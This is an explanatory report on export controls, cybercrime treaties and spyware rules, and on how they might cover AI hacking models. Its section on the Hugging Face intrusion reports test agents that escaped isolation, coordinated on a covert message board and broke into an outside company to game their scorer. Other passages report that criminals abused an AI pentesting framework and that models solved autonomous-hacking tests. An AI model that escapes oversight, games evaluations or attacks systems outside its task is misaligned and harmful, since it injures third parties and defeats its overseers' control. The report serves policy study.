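# International rules on dangerous software and how they could cover AI threats

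## What is dangerous software, and which AI threats are at issue?

Governments restrict some computer programs because people can do harm with them. An exporter may need a licence to send such a program abroad, a seller may face prosecution for supplying it, and states have promised one another to follow certain rules when they buy and use hacking tools. Most of these restrictions predate current AI systems, and their drafters had spyware, criminal malware and programs for designing weapons in mind. AI models can now break into computer networks without human help, at least in tests, and it is unsettled how far the older rules apply to them.

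International law has no single category of dangerous software. Drafters have classified programs by their function, their purpose, or what they help someone build. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty states that agree common lists of goods to license for export, uses function. It defines "intrusion software" as programs that evade or defeat a device's protections in order to take or change data or run instructions from outside. One example is spyware that bypasses a phone's security to copy its messages. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, uses purpose. It requires its parties to punish people who knowingly make or sell programs whose main purpose is computer crime, such as kits for stealing bank passwords.

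Weapons rules usually cover a program because of the item it supports. According to SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, a program normally needs a licence if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of an item on a control list. These lists use technical parameters to define which items need a licence before export. A simulator written for a listed missile would need a licence because the missile does, even though the simulator does not break into computers. Governments can also use what lawyers call a catch-all control to require a licence for an unlisted program because of who will use it or for what, for instance in a chemical weapons programme.

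These approaches can give different answers about the same program. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using it since at least August, and that attacks on South Korean financial institutions had exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Judged by function, ARTEX looks dangerous, since it finds and exploits weaknesses. But its developer says it was meant only for authorised testing, so a rule based on purpose might not cover it. It also has no obvious connection to any listed weapon.

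### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

The Budapest Convention is a binding treaty. States that join it must write its offences into their own criminal law, which their own police and courts then enforce. No international court tries offenders under the convention, and a government that is slow to comply faces little more than complaints from the other parties.

Members of an export control regime commit politically, rather than by treaty, to license the same items. Each government then puts the agreed lists into national law, which binds exporters. Licensing offices, customs services and prosecutors enforce that law. A German company that ships a listed program without a licence breaks German and EU law, rather than the Wassenaar Arrangement itself. SIPRI notes that states interpret the term "specially designed or modified" differently, so some apply the controls more strictly than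 others.

Under a voluntary norm, states say publicly how they intend to behave, but nobody can enforce it. Britain and France began one such effort, the Pall Mall Process, to deal with commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which are hacking tools and services sold commercially, including spyware, hacking for hire, and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* describes the Process's 2025 Code of Practice for States as a set of voluntary commitments on how governments develop, export, buy and use these tools. A government that signs up and then ignores the code may damage its reputation but faces no other penalty.

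Finally, one country can legislate alone and apply its rules to its technology abroad, as the United States does through its export law. A licence requirement can apply to American technology even when one foreign company passes it to another, and the Commerce Department can fine violators or cut them off from American supplies. The law binds companies and individuals directly, and other governments don't have to agree. One example is the US licence order on the models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

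### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers run large amounts of data through it and adjust millions or billions of numbers inside it, called model weights, until its responses improve. SIPRI describes the weights as essentially the model's "knowledge". They are stored in files like any other data, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model.

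With hosted access, a model's weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and users send requests and receive replies over the internet. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open release, the developer publishes the weights of what is then called an open-weight model for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own machines and retrain it, including to stop it from refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

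An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *ARTEX explained*, by Shivam, describes how the ARTEX software uses agents in an attack. An operator supplies a target and an objective. ARTEX breaks the objective into smaller jobs and assigns them to several agents, whose next steps depend on what their earlier tests found, whereas older scanning tools run through a fixed list of checks. The operator of ARTEX need not know what the steps will be.

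### Four test cases

Much depends on what crosses the border, and on whether anyone meant harm. Four cases separate the possibilities.

In a *weights transfer*, private weights go from one country to another, as when a developer copies an unreleased model from its servers in California to a data centre that it rents overseas. Of the AI cases, this most resembles an ordinary export, because there is a sender, a recipient and a file. It is still hard to police. SIPRI points out that such transfers are almost always intangible, so authorities see much less of them than of physical goods and depend on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

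*Remote access* means that someone uses a model hosted in another country without receiving a copy of its weights. ARTEX, for example, has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, so a criminal in one country can direct an attack using a model running in another.

*Open release* means publishing a model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI examined ARTEX installations controlled by attackers and found that they used DeepSeek's Flash models most often, because the models were capable, fairly cheap and did not visibly resist requests framed as penetration testing. The finding does not show how many attackers ran downloaded copies, since DeepSeek's models are also available through a hosted service. ARTEX itself is better evidence of how hard it is to undo publication. Its author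 withdrew the original code on 8 October, but copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition still circulate, and Shivam reports that the security firm Check Point counted more than 1,600 publicly reachable installations in November.

The remaining case is an *uninstructed attack*, in which an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Until the summer of 2026, lawyers treated this case largely as a hypothetical.

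### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff wrote its account with a researcher from Redwood Research.

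OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. From 8 July, some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and others found a way to reach the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

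The agents attacked after encountering practice tasks that were impossible by accident, because the flaw they were meant to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden data, but they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions, though it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the intrusion gained the agents nothing.

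The agents were "uninstructed" only in the sense that nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task before they went ahead. OpenAI speaks of dangerous actions "that no human directed", but this does not rule out human carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several signs of models escaping their test environments, and OpenAI concedes that one of its teams saw message-board activity in late May.

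METR's figures are the best available, but they have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. The counts are approximate, and the judgement about motive is inferred from what the agents wrote.

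### How fast the capability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applied to weakly protected systems.

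AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

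Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI nonetheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), partly because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on it. Both cautions seem right, because the tests provide little evidence about attacks on organisations with well-staffed defences, and a great many organisations lack such defences.

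AISI measures the pace of change differently. It takes a set of hacking tasks, records or estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The size of that margin is hard to determine because the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more and both models solved nearly all of them. The 4.7-month estimate is therefore dated, and probably too long for the models that have come out since.

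These results come from closed models, whose developers can still refuse a request or shut down an account. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models able to do what the Astra models did would be free to download some time in 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match closed models' most recent jumps in performance.

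## How do export control regimes control software?

Four export control regimes account for most of the software on governments' export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that could deliver those weapons. Governments revise their lists about once a year, while AI hacking skills double in months.

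The Wassenaar Arrangement has the broadest scope of the export control regimes. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including the United States, Britain, India, Russia and every EU member except Cyprus. China is not a member and licenses exports under its own law. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, the regime replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee through which the United States and 16 allies restricted exports to communist countries. Russia, the main target of COCOM's controls, was a founding member of Wassenaar and so gained a say in its controls.

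The members keep two lists, a Munitions List for military items and a longer list for dual-use items. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. NTI notes that the Arrangement has no formal way to enforce compliance. The Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna but no inspectors. Governments outside it can copy the lists for free. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, called the lists "a public good".

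### From proposal to licence

A change to the lists begins with a proposal from a member government. The Experts Group, where member states discuss technical details, works on the proposals during the year and recommends wording to the Plenary, the annual meeting of all 42 states, normally held in December. Each government then writes the agreed text into its own law.

A recent change to the rules on industrial lasers went through all of these stages. The Plenary agreed it in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. The European Commission adopted the matching EU regulation on 14 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The regulation took effect on 20 November, almost a year after the Plenary, and raised the general licensing threshold for one class of single-mode laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts (National Law Review, 2026). From that day, a German firm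 selling a 1.5-kilowatt model to India generally no longer needed a licence, although stricter limits still apply to lasers with a very narrow spectrum. If the buyer had been American, the firm could probably have relied on a standing EU authorisation that covers most listed goods going to the United States, Britain, Japan and a few other countries.

The change also affected software. The EU list controls software specially designed to develop or produce lasers that meet its thresholds, so when the laser threshold rose, some of that software dropped off the list too. Wassenaar negotiations are confidential, so outsiders do not know which government proposed the change or who resisted it.

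Britain implements the lists separately. The UK government's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) added routine technical updates from all four regimes to British law. In the British list, a code letter beside an entry shows exporters which regime it came from.

### What counts as software or technology

Wassenaar's dual-use list divides items into nine categories, including electronics, computers and lasers. Each category has separate groups for equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology. In the EU version, the letter D marks software, so entry 4D001 concerns software in category 4 (computers).

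The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) reproduces the regimes' main definitions. Software means one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can run or that can be converted into one. Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product or software, which can include blueprints, formulae, algorithms, manuals or source code, the human-readable text of a program. The two definitions overlap, because the source code of one program can also be information for making another. The EU added "algorithms" to its wording only in 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). How well either definition fits an AI model's weights is disputed.

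Most software entries rely on the "specially designed" test, but the drafters didn't define that phrase. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) puts terms with special definitions in double quotation marks, and other terms normally have their dictionary meaning. "Specially designed" appears without the marks, so national officials have to decide what it means, which helps explain the uneven application that SIPRI observed. The United States wrote its own definition in 2013. It first covers a wide range of items and then excludes those that meet certain conditions, such as when an equivalent part is already in ordinary commercial use.

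The Munitions List covers software for simulating weapon systems only if it was specially designed for military use. The neighbouring entry, on software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, has no such condition, which can make it considerably broader. For example, a program that predicts where nuclear fallout will land could need a licence even if its author wrote it to plan evacuations.

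For technology, the usual test is whether it is "required" for a listed item. The drafters defined this word narrowly, to cover only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. If a company's design files for a powerful laser include drawings of the casing and a method for pushing its output past the licensing threshold, the drawings probably don't need a licence. The method does, even if the buyer intends to use it in an unlisted product.

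### Exemptions for software anyone can get

The General Software Note, which applies to the whole dual-use list, contains a mass-market exemption. Software is not controlled if the public can buy it from stock without restriction, online or over the counter, and install it without substantial help from the supplier.

Software "in the public domain" is also exempt, which here means software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A copyrighted program can therefore qualify if its owner lets anyone pass it on, while a free program whose terms forbid sharing might not. The exemption applies regardless of how much harm the software could do.

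A separate note exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The research exemption covers technology but not software, so a university team that writes a listed program during basic research and keeps it private cannot rely on it to send the program abroad. The team could often escape the control by publishing the program.

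These exemptions make sense for a licensing office, because refusing to license a program that the buyer can download anyway only loses the seller a sale. But the exemptions also mean that the lists offer the least protection against the software that has spread furthest.

### What happened to encryption

Encryption was probably the first kind of software that many governments tried to control in its own right. It scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until the 1970s its main users were armies, diplomats and spies. The United States kept encryption software on its munitions list alongside weapons. To sell it abroad, companies often had to offer a version with shorter keys, which intelligence agencies could break more easily.

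In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible breach of export law, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then web browsers and online shops needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals.

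The US government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the dual-use list at the end of 1996. In January 2000, it let companies export retail encryption products of any key length to most countries after a technical review. The Wassenaar states exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from controls in 1998 and removed that limit in 2000.

Controls on encryption became much looser, but they did not disappear. Encryption still has its own part of the Wassenaar list, and the General Software Note's mass-market exemption does not apply to it. A narrower exemption within the encryption section now covers most retail products, and NTI records that members revised this exemption again in 2012. The public-domain exemption does apply to encryption, so published code is not controlled. Specialised and custom products can still need a licence.

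PGP's spread made the old export controls look futile, but it did not end them by itself. The United States reformed its controls in 2000, almost nine years after PGP's release, and much of the pressure for change came from companies that wanted to sell encryption. The case for allowing encryption was also unusually strong, because it protects ordinary people from criminals. Controls on a tool with fewer legitimate buyers might last longer, even after copies had leaked.

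### Software in the other regimes

The Australia Group lists certain nucleic acid synthesisers, machines that build strands of DNA or RNA from chemicals, and some of the software used with them. The worry is that someone could use a synthesiser to make the genetic material of a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample. The list covers automated machines that can produce strands above a certain length, along with software designed for those machines that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data, meaning the DNA "letters" stored as text.

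The entry does not cover a program that designs DNA sequences unless it was written for a listed synthesiser, even if the program would be useful to a weapons programme. Listing more machines can also extend the control to more software. The Australia Group recently lowered the threshold for synthesisers from strands longer than 1,500 bases (the units of DNA) to strands longer than 500, and dropped a condition about error rates. According to the National Law Review, the new threshold entered EU law in November 2026. Software for the newly listed machines also came under control, without the drafters needing to rewrite the software entry.

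The Australia Group has 42 member countries plus the EU. Its experts discussed artificial intelligence at their June 2026 plenary in Paris and noted "both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). The group announced no control on AI software.

The Missile Technology Control Regime lists software for developing, producing or using missiles and related equipment. One of its entries, which the EU adopted in 2025, covers software for operating facilities that recreate the heat and airflow of missile flight. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists software for nuclear equipment, including certain machine tools that could make parts for a bomb or an enrichment plant.

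### Reaching items that are on no list

Governments cannot list everything a weapons programme might buy, so they rely on catch-all controls for unlisted items. Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for such an item if the authorities say it may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that could carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows an item is intended for one of these uses must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

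Some places require a licence on weaker evidence. According to a European Commission notice (2026), Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions require one as soon as an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses. For example, a Flemish company that sells ordinary engineering software must apply for a licence before exporting if it learns that its customer shares an address with a missile institute.

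Catch-all controls can cover technology that nobody foresaw, but they depend on an exporter or an official knowing something about the buyer. That is realistic when a company ships a product to a named laboratory, but much less so when thousands of strangers download a file.

The UN Security Council has made part of this system compulsory for all UN members, including those outside the regimes. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups, and to maintain export controls on related materials. It defines these as materials, equipment and technology that treaties, regimes or national lists already cover. It does not name software or prescribe a control list. A committee reviews what states have done but cannot punish governments that do little. The resolution does not cover programs useful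 only for breaking into computers.

### When consensus failed

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar's members have struggled to agree on controls for new technologies. Helder writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to Wassenaar's list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) gives a similar account. A January 2024 European Commission policy paper refers only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

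"Consistently" is probably too strong, since NTI records that members agreed new controls on supersonic flight and submarine propulsion technology at the end of 2022, and on high-performance electronics a year later. The Plenary also kept revising existing entries. In 2025, besides easing the laser thresholds, it removed underwater lighting and vision systems that members no longer considered militarily significant. The blockage seems to affect mainly the technologies Western governments most wanted to add, such as quantum computers and advanced chips. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, has continued to tighten its lists.

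Governments responded with like-minded controls, which are matching national controls that a group of states adopts outside a regime's consensus procedure. Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries that wrote national lists of emerging technologies: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden. Britain introduced its own entry in April 2024. In September 2024, the United States added controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some related items. It waived the licence requirement for exporting many of them to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a commercial reason to copy the American list.

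This approach is quicker than waiting for Russia, but the European lists differed in wording, legal form and coverage, so a product might need a licence in Madrid and not in Vienna. Article 10 of the EU's dual-use regulation partly remedies this by letting one member state require a licence for an item on another's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published an updated compilation of those lists in July. Countries outside the group, especially China, can still sell whatever they make themselves.

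The EU then replaced part of this patchwork with a common list. The Commission can add an item to the list only if it reflects an international commitment that the member states have accepted. The Commission had usually waited for the regimes to agree. In May 2025, the member states confirmed that they would control certain items even though Wassenaar as a whole had not reached consensus, and the Commission treated that as a sufficient commitment. The new entries took effect on 15 November 2025 and are known as the 500 series because of their numbers, such as 4A506 for quantum computers.

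The member states accepted further commitments in April 2026, and the Commission added them through Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, the same regulation that eased the laser rules. The additions mainly cover chips and the machines that make them. The 2025 entries already covered the most powerful chips. The National Law Review reports that the new ones also cover chips with roughly a quarter of that computing power, if they are designed for data centres and deliver enough performance for their area. The EU also loosened a control by removing some quantum computing technology from the list. EU sanctions ban exports to Russia of every item on the dual-use list, with some exceptions, so European companies now cannot sell Russia the items that it reportedly kept off the Wassenaar list.

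Norway, which is outside the EU, normally copies the EU list into its own regulations and will probably do so again, according to Mondaq (2026). Matching controls can therefore spread without a new regime or treaty, but only among governments that already agree with one another.

None of the 500-series entries from 2025 names AI software. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* describes one new entry for software that extracts the layout of a chip and another for software used to develop or produce parts of quantum computers. According to the National Law Review, the software added in 2026 is mostly for developing, producing or using the newly listed chipmaking equipment. The EU has listed chips that developers use to train and run AI models, but it has not added an entry for the models.

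Wassenaar's next Plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026. If the members agreed there to add a type of AI software to the control list, and the EU acted as quickly as it did with lasers, European exporters would need a licence for that software from about November 2027.

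## What happened when states put hacking software on a control list?

Wassenaar's members have agreed once before, in December 2013, to control software because it helps people break into computers. American companies and researchers objected to the wording, the members rewrote part of it in 2017, and the United States did not apply the controls until March 2022.

### Why states listed surveillance tools

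After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights violations. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the suppliers. One of the best-known products was FinFisher. According to the law and policy site Just Security, its makers marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how computers update their software. Human rights groups campaigned for limits on these exports, and governments responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

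The dual-use list was an odd place for hacking software, because member states are supposed to choose items for their importance to military capabilities. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, Bromley and Maletta (2025) call the new items "single-use" technologies, since their only intended customers are police and intelligence agencies.

The members listed phone interception equipment in 2012, network surveillance systems and items related to intrusion software in 2013, and two more kinds of police surveillance tool in 2019.

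The network surveillance entry caused little trouble. It covers systems that analyse internet traffic, extract and index what people send, search it by personal details such as a name or email address, and map who is in contact with whom. A product has to do all of these things to need a licence, so the entry catches few ordinary network tools.

### What the definition covers

To count as intrusion software, a program must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", meaning the defences built into a computer or other networked device. It must also extract data, change data, or alter the way another program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

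The definition covers phone spyware, as well as exploits that get past a browser's defences and run an attacker's commands. It doesn't cover a program that deletes every file on a computer without trying to hide or get round a defence. Many tools that security companies write to test their clients' systems also meet the definition, because it doesn't depend on who uses the program or whether the computer's owner has agreed. A note excludes a few common programming tools, such as debuggers, which examine running code.

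The 2013 entries covered systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Another entry covered technology for developing intrusion software. Exporters don't need a licence for the intrusion software itself.

Suppose a police force buys a spyware system. A program on the force's server builds the spyware, sends it to a suspect's phone and later activates the phone's microphone through it. The seller needs a licence to export the server program, but the spyware on the phone is not on the control list. A journalist who flies abroad with an infected phone is therefore not exporting a listed item.

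People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had wanted to restrict large commercial surveillance systems while leaving researchers free to exchange malware and exploits. The site's contributors accepted that this was the intent but doubted that the wording achieved it. A tester's toolkit often contains both a hidden program and the code that installs it, and they could not see a clear line between the two. The technology entry made the problem worse because it could cover the knowledge needed to write an exploit, even though exploits themselves were not on the list.

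### The American draft of 2015

The EU added the entries to its own list in 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, was responsible for this. The bureau published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015.

The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It covered penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything with rootkit capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence on a computer, or zero-day capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Applicants might also have to hand over source code.

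The Bureau promised to look favourably on exports to most foreign offices of American companies and to certain close allies, and it expected to issue broad licences to some customers. It admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect business, so it had published a draft and asked for comments.

The government received almost 300 comments. Its later account of the dispute, in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), sorts the objections into three groups. Many commenters said the entries were too broad and described the technology badly. Many complained of a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and many warned that the technology control could cripple security research.

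The rules would have burdened transfers within companies as well as between them. Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 told SecurityWeek that a multinational might need a licence to send penetration testing software from one subsidiary to another. Four members of Congress warned in July 2015 that companies might be unable to share threat information with their foreign affiliates in time.

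### A researcher reports a flaw

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in an office router made by a German company. She writes an exploit that gets past the router's defences and runs her own commands, along with a technical note explaining how it works. She wants to send both to the manufacturer so its engineers can fix the flaw.

Her exploit counts as intrusion software, which is not itself on the list. Her note is the problem, because it explains how to develop intrusion software and she has not published it. Under the 2015 draft, she would probably have needed a licence to send it to Germany. Because the manufacturer did not yet know about the flaw, officials might also have treated her work as supporting a zero-day exploit and presumed against granting the licence. Routers of that model would have stayed vulnerable while she waited for a decision.

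American export rules do not apply to published technology, so she could have avoided all this by posting the note on a public website. The draft would therefore have let her reveal the flaw to anyone, including criminals, but not report it privately to the manufacturer.

Switching to an American manufacturer might not have helped, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The members of Congress pointed out that researchers often send reports to anonymous email addresses set up for the purpose, and cannot know who will read them.

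A description of the flaw without the method for exploiting it might have fallen outside the control. But engineers often need the method to reproduce the flaw and check that they have fixed it.

### Repairing the text

The US government dropped the draft. Rewriting it would not have changed the Wassenaar wording, so American officials went back to the other members to renegotiate that wording. They brought advisers from the security industry, including Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security.

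The American delegation wanted researchers to be able to exchange exploit code across borders, and companies to be able to move testing tools between their own offices. The first attempt failed, and in December 2016 the members agreed to only minor changes. SecurityWeek reported that some people blamed the EU. Its members made up more than half of the 41 states that had to agree, and they already had the 2013 text in their law. SecurityWeek suggested that the EU had political motives and the Americans had economic ones. That seems unfair to the researchers, whose main complaint was that the control would make computers less safe. Moussouris called the result "less than we wanted to accomplish this round" and said the delegation already knew it would have to return.

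It did better in December 2017, when the members narrowed the entries on equipment and software. They replaced a broad phrase, which covered operating or communicating with intrusion software, with "command and control". They also excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. Most importantly for researchers, they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, or for "cyber incident response", which means sharing information to deal with an attack.

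The researcher in Chicago could now send her note to Germany without a licence, but the exemption would not apply if she sold the same note to a spyware company. The members had started with a definition based on what software does, and now had to ask why someone was sharing information about it.

The states did not exempt penetration testing tools. Bromley and Maletta found signs that some governments use the list's entries to control advanced testing tools and certain exploits. For *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, Bromley and Brockmann (2026) interviewed a government official who said that the entries cover exploits, except those connected to vulnerability disclosure. An exploit company told them much the same. This is hard to reconcile with what the negotiators told Just Security, and it means that whether a company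 needs a licence can depend on which government it asks.

It is hard to tell how much of the 2017 text came from the researchers. According to the Federal Register account, public comments and pressure from Congress, companies, academics and campaigners led to the decision to renegotiate. Moussouris's place on the delegation gave researchers a direct route into the negotiations, but these were confidential, so the public cannot trace particular phrases to particular people. The researchers also had powerful allies, and governments could check their objection against everyday practice.

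The United States published its new rule on 21 October 2021. The Commerce Department then delayed the start date from January to 7 March 2022, according to the freight company Mohawk Global. The rule created an exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that removes the need for a licence in most cases. Exporters cannot use it for countries under the strictest embargoes. With some exclusions, they also cannot use it to supply government users in a long list of countries or private users in a shorter list. China and Russia are on both lists.

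An American company can therefore sell a listed testing tool to a German bank without a licence, but generally needs one to sell it to a Chinese ministry. The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Whether a sale needs a licence depends much more on the customer, and much less on the tool, than it would have under the 2015 draft.

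### The case that the controls helped

Licence refusals are the best evidence that the controls had an effect. According to SIPRI, EU member states turned down 67 applications to export cyber-surveillance tools in 2020 and 2021. These refusals stopped sales that companies wanted to make, at least by that route. However, the figure covers every kind of listed surveillance tool, and readers cannot tell from it whether the buyers found another supplier.

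Figures for intrusion software alone are less informative. Bromley and Maletta report between 7 and 25 licence applications or approvals a year in EU states from 2015, but caution that the numbers mean little unless we know which products were involved. A low figure could mean that companies exported little spyware, or that they exported it without applying for a licence. Only 14 member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022.

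Licensing also allows prosecutors to charge people who export listed software without permission. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. The charges do not prove guilt, but they were possible only because the list had created a licence requirement, and FinFisher was the kind of product that the drafters had in mind.

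The entries also apply in at least 22 states outside Wassenaar that have adopted its dual-use list, in many cases by copying the EU's version. The list gave governments an agreed technical description of spyware, which they could use in later measures, including the Pall Mall Process.

### The case that they failed

Spyware is still widely available, and the market does not appear to have shrunk. DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) traced 435 entities in 42 countries that were connected with the market. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reported that the count had passed 500 by March 2026. Some of the increase may come from researchers looking harder, and nobody knows how large the market would have grown without controls.

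Wassenaar membership is part of the explanation. Bromley and Maletta looked for companies that make spyware, a much narrower group, and found 43, with 25 in Wassenaar countries and 18 outside. Israel, which is not a member, has the most with 11. It has adopted the Wassenaar list through its own law, but Korzak notes that its controls on intrusion software are less strict than those agreed in 2013. She adds that companies can easily avoid licensing by moving offices and operations to another country, but she doesn't say how many have done so.

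She also argues that the long American delay limited what the entries could achieve. That is true for the wider trade in hacking tools, but the delay probably mattered little for spyware. Bromley and Maletta found only one spyware maker in the United States, compared with nine in Italy, where the EU's controls had applied since 2014.

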